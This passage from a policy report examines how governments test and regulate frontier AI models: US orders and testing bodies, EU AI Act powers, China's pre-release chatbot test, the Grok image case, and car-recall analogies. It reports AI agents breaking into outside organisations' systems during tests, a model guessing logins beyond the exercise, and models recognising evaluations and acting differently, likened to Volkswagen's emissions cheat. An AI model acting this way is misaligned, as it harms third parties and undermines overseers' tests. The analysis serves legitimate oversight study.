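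One can make this argument without disliking the president. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published the day GPT-5.6 came out, called the order an involuntary licensing system in practice. Conner also acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The administration says there is no licensing. The order forbids it, and according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The August framework has "voluntary" in its title, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, writes that the government invites developers to take part but does not compel them. On this view, the export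 controls were a separate response to a specific danger and ended once it had passed.

Conner is right about the effect, I think the evidence shows, but overstates one point.

 

He writes that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release, and there is no public evidence that it had refused a request about the model. The order followed a jailbreak. That should worry developers more than punishment for noncompliance would, because cooperating with the testers did not protect Anthropic.

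The case for the word "licensing" is strongest for early access, where the government's own list describes 28 messages about cleared partners. It is weaker for general release, because OpenAI waited 12 days to release GPT-5.6 and nobody knows what would have happened if it had gone ahead. By September the White House was also asking developers to withhold new models from British testers, again without a published rule.

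A normal licensing system would at least have criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the US system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, provided a law sets out a fair and open process based on technical facts. Anthropic and the government therefore disagree more about how the government used this power than about whether it should have it.

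### What happened to the US centre

The US centre is the body best placed to supply those technical facts, but it has lost two directors since April. The first was hired and fired within days that month, ABC News reports. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been filling in since.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on individual models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its July assessment of Kimi K3 was among the last. It still issues guidance on testing methods, but buyers cannot learn from that guidance which models are easy to hijack.

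According to two former officials who spoke anonymously, officials asked the centre's staff in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry or the president. Others think such a small centre needs powerful allies, and that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more of both.

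Both could turn out to be right, since a tester can gain influence in private while the public loses its only independent source of results. The Fable case already looked like this, because the centre's tests came before a decision that affected users around the world, and nobody outside has seen those tests. The new reporting line probably did not cause the centre to stop publishing, because the reports had stopped by August and the former officials describe the request as recent. But it makes the lack of reports harder to trust. A published finding that was awkward for the White House or a major American developer would be good evidence that the centre is still independent.

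### Should the NSA set the test and mark it?

The NSA and its partner agencies, not the centre, are responsible for the hacking tests that determine which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outside experts can't catch mistakes.

Under the order, the Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency share the job of building the tests, and the director must consult several officials. But the director alone makes the final decision, and everyone consulted works for the same president.

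The US road safety regulator also combines the two jobs, but it works in public, where a manufacturer or a university can dispute the result. Secrecy is the bigger problem with the NSA's role. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model won't get the 30-day review, and nobody outside will know. The agency also has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws, because it spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

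The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards before the agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

The second idea would take little effort and would remove much of the suspicion of favouritism. The first would help catch technical errors, but these centres already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but not very independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Letting them publish even a short unclassified verdict would make the check more convincing.

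### The bills before Congress

None of these arrangements is based on a law written for AI. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would change this, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

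| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to others |

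The MONITOR Act would write into law the licensing that critics say already exists in practice. Approval before release would not have been enough in June, because the government learned of Amazon's finding after its testers had examined Fable and the model was on sale. A regulator would also need a way to act on faults that appear after release, and a rule for telling serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

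The SAFE AI Act would change testing the most, because evaluators inside a company could follow a model through its development instead of receiving it shortly before launch. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months, and at that pace several generations of models would come out before the evaluators had their full powers.

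All three proposals give the new job to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order and has left its testing centre without a permanent director. Conner wants any power to restrict a model to come with published reasons, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Those protections would matter whichever bill passed, because without them a regulator could issue another order like the one in June, with stronger legal authority but no more explanation than was given then.

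## Testing backed by law: the EU, China and the Grok image case

The European Union already has most of the powers that the three American bills would create. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to demand documents and access from developers, and the Commission can fine them or restrict their models. China, unlike the EU, requires every public chatbot to pass a test before release. Regulators had already had a chance to use legal powers on a released product in January 2026, when the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale.

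### The EU's powers, article by article

The AI Act covers all general-purpose models, but developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Four articles of the Act, in the version in force since late July 2026, let the Commission enforce these duties.

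Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. A developer may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

*Evaluation.* Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can do this only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

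Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so this power is of little use to an office that cannot test well. A withdrawal does not have to meet that condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". If a developer offers to make changes, the Commission can make the offer binding.

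Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring a required measure. It must first show the developer its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

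The European Commission set detailed rules for evaluations later, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August. The rules allow the Commission to ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the tests, which UK AISI could only ask developers to do voluntarily.

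The same regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. There must be a risk of serious damage and evidence that appears, at first sight, to show that the developer has broken the Act.

These rights are stronger than those any published voluntary agreement gives a government tester, but by early December the Commission had publicly used only the first.

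### What the Commission has done since August

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Mätzler describes its approach during that year as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the office, so this is a first-hand view from the developers' side.

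The Commission sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public has it. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

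The Commission can now demand to know how many reported faults OpenAI and Anthropic fixed, which voluntary testing never made public. A company that gives a false figure risks a fine. The public may still not see the figure, because the Act protects business secrets.

The harder cases came from the summer's tests, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission further asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models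 are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report covered in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The EU may not have a case, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents attacked their targets during tests. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Act. The people who spoke to Bloomberg think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. That reading seems better if the company already sells the model in Europe, since a developer can hardly assess a model's risks properly while ignoring what the model did in testing. It is much less convincing for a model that nobody outside the company has used, and a court may have to decide.

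The answer matters beyond these two companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test. The model had guessed login details that it treated as within the rules of the exercise. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU can require a company to explain how it protects its customers from a model, but may have no power over the tests in which these models have done the most visible damage.

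### Who would carry out an evaluation

The enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe gives a similar figure, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 people working on AI safety. UK AISI has more than twice as many technical staff and does not have to write legal decisions or defend them in court.

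The office therefore depends on outsiders. In June it gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom it can appoint directly to carry out evaluations. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of contract work on AI safety, including weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. That would pay for developing many tests, but it is less than two months of UK AISI's budget.

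Finding contractors who are both skilled and independent will be difficult. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the organisations with the most experience of testing unreleased models, such as Apollo Research and Irregular, got that experience by working with developers. The rule does not ban them, and a strict ban would be a mistake while so few people can do the work. But a developer facing a fine has good reason to object to a tester who recently worked for a competitor.

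The office has not yet published an evaluation that found something the developer had missed, which would be the clearest evidence of its ability. Uuk summarises an open letter calling on European leaders to build the EU's capacity to check companies' claims, because the Act's most demanding rules still rely on what developers declare about themselves. The letter is right to put this capacity first, since access to a model's weights is of little use to an office that lacks the people to examine them.

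### China's test before release

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Any chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register before the public can use it. The company, or a firm it hires, runs the first tests and files the results with its provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials then test the product with their own questions, and the national office makes the final decision. Several hundred services have registered.

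China's standards committee set out the technical requirements in 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It also sets a minimum size and a pass mark for each of three question banks.

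| What the questions test | Size of the bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Refusal of forbidden requests | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Willingness to answer permitted questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a chatbot has to answer political questions in a way that officials accept.

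Political control is central to this test. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image, alongside terrorism, violence and obscenity. A model that accurately described the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably fail those questions. The US centre found that DeepSeek and Kimi models repeated more of the party's claims in Chinese than in English. The test may be part of the reason, though training on Chinese text could have a similar effect.

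A pass shows that a product gave acceptable answers to most of a sample of set questions, but it is weak evidence about rarer failures. A chatbot that refuses only 93% of forbidden requests has roughly a one in ten chance of passing a 300-question test with a 95% pass mark. Even one that meets the standard exactly would answer one forbidden request in 20. The pass marks also don't measure how long the refusals would hold against someone who spends hours attacking them, which UK AISI's safeguard tests are meant to measure.

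The test also doesn't show what a model could do for a capable attacker. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, recommends tests of dangerous capabilities and red-teaming before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. China's compulsory test was built for a different purpose. A company can pass it with filters around its chatbot and then publish the model's weights, which anyone abroad can run without the filters.

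Supervision continues after release. Officials can inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the problem. The regulator said that in the first stage of a 2025 campaign it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. The figure shows that the regulator acts often, but because it includes face-swapping apps, "undressing" apps and unregistered services, it doesn't measure how many approved chatbots later turned out to be faulty.

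China's system has one advantage over the voluntary ones in that companies must satisfy the regulator before they launch a model. It also shows why the value of a legal power to test depends on its purpose. The same procedure can keep both instructions for violence and honest accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown from the public, and readers can't tell from a pass rate which of the two it mostly measures.

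### How Grok's images came to light

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. People began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and it posted the results publicly, often under the woman's own photograph. Some of the edited pictures showed children.

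Victims, other users and journalists noticed the problem because the images were public. Months earlier, in August 2025, a reporter for The Verge had found that xAI's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. By then it was clear that the company's safeguards for images of real people were weak, but no regulator had required it to test them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 images. X had once sued the group, so it was not a neutral party, but the sample is large enough to establish the scale. The count for children is less certain because it rests on a small number of images and on guesses about age.

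### Which regulators acted, and how

Regulators mostly used laws about online content and personal data. The EU's powers over AI models were still seven months away.

| Authority | Law | Main steps in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India's technology ministry | Information technology law | 2 January: gave X 72 hours to report what it had done |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Rules on online content | 10 and 11 January: blocked Grok |
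| Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Online Safety Act | 5 January: contacted X; 12 January: opened an investigation |
| California's attorney general | State law | 14 January: opened an investigation; 16 January: demanded that xAI stop |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 8 January: ordered X to keep documents; 26 January: opened formal proceedings |
| British and Irish data protection authorities | Data protection law | 3 and 17 February: opened investigations |

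Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but the Online Safety Act did not cover every kind of chatbot, so Ofcom could not treat images made privately in the separate Grok app in the same way. The Commission's case was partly about whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them, as very large platforms must. That question comes closest to a pre-deployment test, but the Commission raised it after the harm had occurred.

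### What xAI changed, and whether it worked

On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images by replying to Grok. Free users could still make the same pictures with the edit button or in the Grok app. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims, saying it turned an unlawful service into a premium one. The change probably reduced the number of images, because most users do not pay, but it did not alter what Grok would generate.

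On 14 January X announced a fix that would stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, no matter which user asked. X would also stop users from creating such pictures in places where they are illegal. By then two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation.

Nobody outside the company measured the effect across the whole product. The best public check came from nine Reuters reporters, who gave the Grok app photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, a drop of that size could be chance. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the flood of images seen earlier.

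The second repair therefore seems to have worked in public posts but largely failed in the app. This gave victims some protection, because a picture posted under a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of people she knows. But anyone could still make the picture privately and post it elsewhere. Rival chatbots refused the same requests when Reuters tried them, so current safeguards can block such requests.

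In response, Britain also moved to ban tools designed to undress people in images, and the EU banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or images of child sexual abuse. The EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules*. In a future case like Grok's, the Commission could enforce a clear prohibition without needing to argue about a platform's risk assessment.

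### Grok and the voluntary cases compared

The US centre's takeover of ChatGPT Agent is the most useful case of voluntary testing to compare with Grok, because both products were already on sale with a serious fault.

| | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Grok images, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was anyone testing for the harm? | Yes, OpenAI and the US centre | No government test made public |
| How fast was the correction? | One business day after the report | About two weeks to the main repair, which was incomplete |
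| Who confirmed it? | OpenAI; no published government retest | X announced it; journalists found that it had not reached the app |

Voluntary testing did better on the first point, but only because the testers chose to look for that fault. UK AISI and the US centre concentrate on national security, and xAI did not sign its American testing agreement until May 2026. Even a willing tester would have had trouble testing for the worst images, because British law made it a crime to create them, with no clear exception for safety work. In November 2025 the government proposed a change to let authorised testers check whether a model can produce them.

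Speed is a less fair comparison, because OpenAI wanted to close a hole that attackers could use against its customers. In the Grok case, customers were harming other people with a feature the company had promoted, and Musk at first joked about the pictures. A voluntary agreement works best when the developer agrees that there is a fault. When it doesn't, somebody has to be able to insist on a repair. The repair that addressed Grok's fault came after governments began to insist, but public anger and political pressure were growing at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the law.

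Neither system did well on the third point. Regulators had the power to demand internal figures from X, but when the company announced that it had fixed the problem, none of them published a test to confirm it. One of the least expensive steps they could have taken in January was to send a few hundred requests from several countries to both X and the app, which would have shown within a day where the fix had failed.

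### Are legal powers too slow, and do they make companies less candid?

The EU's record so far supports the first complaint. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and in early December the Commission was still reading the replies to its questions. In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. To fine OpenAI, the Commission would have to give it at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and OpenAI could then go to court.

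Supporters can reply that a fine is the last step and that most of the pressure comes earlier. X changed Grok within days of the first official demands, long before any European investigation finished. The AI Act also has interim measures for emergencies. The American order against Fable 5 was far quicker, but much of the EU's delay comes from protections that Anthropic lacked in June. I would accept weeks of delay before a fine but very little before an order to stop an urgent harm, provided the developer could challenge the order soon afterwards.

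The second complaint, also heard in Britain, is that companies will become less candid. This is partly justified in the EU, because the AI Office both tests and investigates. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act as a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". Legal duties had been in force for a year by then and had not made companies especially open with the EU.

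But companies still benefit from cooperating. The Commission spared some developers a formal request because they had already been talking to it, and under the Act it must take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Voluntary disclosure has limits, though, since OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents that the office judged inadequate. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

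A separate enforcement body might protect candour better, but it would have made little difference in the Grok case. The evidence was public from the first day, but no one had both the authority to demand a repair and the curiosity to check it.

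## Cars and medicines: finding and correcting faults after sale

The Grok case showed how hard it is to confirm that a product already on sale has been fixed, a problem that regulators of cars and medicines have worked on for decades. They accept that checks before sale will miss some faults, so they also look for faults in products already in use. They can make companies correct those faults, though both systems have failed badly at times.

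### Cars that makers certify themselves

An American car maker certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards and can then sell it without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, can check the car afterwards. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale.

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, shows how much this system relies on the maker's own certification. Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after certifying that they met every applicable standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the regulator opened an audit the same day to examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the car.

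NHTSA also crash-tests new cars. Because it buys them from ordinary dealers, makers cannot send it specially prepared ones. Some tests check whether a car meets the legal minimum. Others produce the five-star ratings that buyers see. For those, the agency runs cars into a rigid barrier at 35 mph, hits them from the side, and measures the forces on dummies inside. A poor rating does not keep a car off the market, but it gives the maker a commercial reason to improve it.

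Makers can still design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Makers strengthened their cars, and scores rose. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only one earned a good rating again. Similarly, an AI developer that trains a model on a known set of attacks can unintentionally protect it against those attacks but not against others.

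### From a complaint to a recall

Many defects do not show up in crash tests because they appear only after years of wear or in situations the tests do not include. NHTSA finds these defects through investigations, which usually run as follows.

1. *Signals.* Owners file complaints, and makers must regularly submit data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. Anyone can also petition for an investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis that came with three links to videos. The agency opened a file 16 days after receiving it.
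2. *Preliminary evaluation.* Investigators demand data from the maker and decide whether the problem deserves more work.
3. *Engineering analysis.* They test vehicles and compare them with rival makes. This stage typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.
4. *Recall.* Most makers agree to one before the agency forces them. If a maker refuses, NHTSA convenes a panel to decide whether to order it, as E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains, and the maker can contest an order in court. The maker must notify owners and repair the cars free.
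5. *Follow-up.* The maker reports every quarter how many cars it has repaired. If the agency doubts the repair, it can open a "recall query", which is an investigation of the fix itself.

Tesla owners complained that their power steering had become heavy or failed, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in July 2023. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 and fixed the fault with a remote software update. Quartz (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in June 2026.

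Other cases end without a recall. NHTSA investigated a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone and found about 100 crashes, none with injuries, before closing the case, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency also dropped a case about unexpected braking because the demonstrated hazard was low. That decision may well have been right, but it took more than four years.

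Under a separate reporting rule for driver-assistance software, makers have had to tell NHTSA since 2021 about crashes in which such a system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. These reports bring out facts that no other source has. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a Missouri motorway in April 2025, killing the woman driving it. Local reports did not mention driver assistance, but Tesla stated in its filing that the system was on, while blacking out its account of what happened.

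The duty works only if makers report on time. In October 2025 the regulator, NHTSA, told Tesla in a letter (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) that many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. According to Electrek, Tesla reported one fatal crash seven months late and started developing a software change the next day. Tesla later estimated that the change might have affected only three of the nine crashes then under investigation.

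### How many cars get the repair

A recall does little good if owners ignore it. NHTSA publishes each maker's progress in repairing recalled vehicles, and Tesla's figures show how much the kind of repair matters. The table draws on NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Reports* (2026) for Autopilot (23V838), unlatched hoods (24V554), power steering (25V092), air bags (24V967) and horn pads (25V172).

| Fault | Repair | Cars recalled | Completed | After |
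|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Software | 2,031,220 | 98.8% | 8 quarters |
| Failure to detect an open hood | Software | 1,849,638 | 99.3% | 8 quarters |
| Loss of power steering | Software | 376,241 | 99.9% | 5 quarters |
| Air bag that may tear | New part | 487 | 74.9% | 6 quarters |
| Wrong horn pad | New part | 91 | 72.5% | 5 quarters |

The two hardware recalls covered very few cars, so their exact percentages mean little, but the gap is expected when owners have to visit a workshop. Software fixes also reach cars sooner. The first quarterly report on the Autopilot recall showed 90% of the cars as fixed, compared with 25% in the first report on the air bag recall.

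A car counts as "completed" if the repair has been installed or if the car turned out not to need it, so a maker could reach 100% with an update that doesn't fix the fault.

An AI company that hosts its own model would reach a completion rate close to 100% almost at once, while one that has released the weights could not even calculate the rate. For a hosted model, a regulator would learn almost nothing from the completion rate and would learn more by checking whether the repair works.

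### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case without a recall, though it criticised Tesla's marketing, according to AgriNews (2023).

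More Teslas then ran into emergency vehicles parked on highways, and in 2021 the agency started again. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing report, covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three patterns:

- In 211, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.
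- In 145, it left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. The agency compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and concluded that it encouraged drivers to trust it more than they should and did too little to keep them attentive. The defect was in how ordinary people predictably used the product, not in a broken part, so the case resembles many AI faults more closely than a recall over a cracked brake line does.

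NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December the company filed a recall of about two million cars. Tesla's update enlarged the on-screen warnings in some models and checked the driver's attention more strictly just after Autopilot came on and near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to start the system with one pull of a lever instead of two, so drivers would be less confused about which functions were on.

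### Did the update work?

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query into the repair. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency knew by then of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and they fell into the same three patterns. The document does not list any of them as causing an injury.

The agency had also tested the update at its own research centre. Its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a May letter to Tesla, lists further problems. The one-pull option was off by default, and drivers could change the setting while the car was moving. Tesla had altered the new attention checks after releasing them. It had also issued separate updates to address skidding and other crashes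 that NHTSA had raised, but had left them out of the recall.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy" (quoted in Transport Topics, *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*). Missy Cummings, a researcher who has advised NHTSA, doubts that any version of this repair could fully work. She told Fortune (2024) that people's minds wander once a car steers itself, even if their eyes stay on the road.

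Twenty crashes would be terrible if the updated cars had driven a few million miles on Autopilot, but might be a large improvement if they had driven a billion. NHTSA therefore demanded weekly mileage with and without the update, along with counts of warnings and suspensions and the software version in each car that crashed. A company that fails to answer such a letter faces fines of up to $27,168 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $136 million.

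The inquiry has lasted more than two and a half years, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and Tesla dropped Autopilot in the United States the following month, according to Electrek (2026). Cars already on the road presumably still have it. NHTSA has shifted much of its attention to Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 it began an engineering analysis of how that system performs in glare, fog and dust, covering about 3.2 million cars.

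Tesla has been slow to answer NHTSA, and the public cannot read all of its answers. In a separate case about traffic violations, Tesla told the agency that it expected to process ten incidents a week and would need more time. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's answers about Full Self-Driving is entirely confidential. Even with these limits, NHTSA's legal powers get it more data than any AI tester receives.

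In a newer case, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars in December 2025 because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. The company said it had updated every car by November 2025. Yet most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after the update, and in November 2026 the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Passing a stopped school bus is a specific act that cameras record, so it is much easier to tell whether this repair worked than whether Tesla's drivers pay more attention.

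### Volkswagen's two sets of instructions

From the 2009 model year onwards, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with a fault that it did not want anyone to find. Their software could distinguish an emissions test from normal driving.

Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds with nobody steering. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Volkswagen in September 2015, software in the company's cars recognised these tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but made them much less effective on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

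The study that exposed this fraud was meant to show that diesel cars could be cleaner than those in Europe. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner, and paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The American limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

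| Car | On the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Mostly at or below it |

Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. The BMW showed that the equipment worked and that a diesel could keep its emissions low on the road. The study tested only three cars, so it could not show how widespread the problem was, but differences this large were very unlikely to be due to chance or aggressive driving.

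The engineers published their results in May 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical issues and unexpected driving conditions. In December it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. California's air regulator then tested the repaired cars itself, in the laboratory and on the road, a kind of follow-up test that many AI testers have been unable to do. It found that the update had helped only slightly. The regulators made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why, and in September 2015 it admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests.

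About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and the affair cost the company more than €30 billion. The European Union added road measurements to its own approval tests from September 2017. At first it let new types of car emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because road measurements are less precise.

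### Where the comparison with AI models holds

Evaluation awareness creates the same basic problem as Volkswagen's software. The test may be accurate and repeatable but still reveal little about ordinary use. Repeating it doesn't help, because the Jetta would have kept passing on the rollers. The engineers learned something new only when they measured the car's emissions on the road.

In other respects an AI model is a harder case. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the deception into the software, where investigators could look for it. A model can learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone intending it, and no particular line of code contains that behavior. The car relied on a handful of signals, so turning the steering wheel during a test might have been enough to defeat the detection, whereas a language model can use anything in the text, including an implausible name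 or a task that is slightly too neat.

The Volkswagens always polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, so a regulator could treat the laboratory figure as the best case. A model's awareness that it is being tested can shift its result in either direction, so a tester cannot simply add a safety margin.

Road tests are much easier for cars than for AI models. Driving a Jetta from Los Angeles to Seattle adds only slightly to pollution, but nobody can responsibly let a model attack real software projects to measure how often it does so. OpenAI's replays of its staff's past coding work are only a partial substitute. The closest equivalent to a road test is examining what deployed models have already done for customers, which only the developers can do at present.

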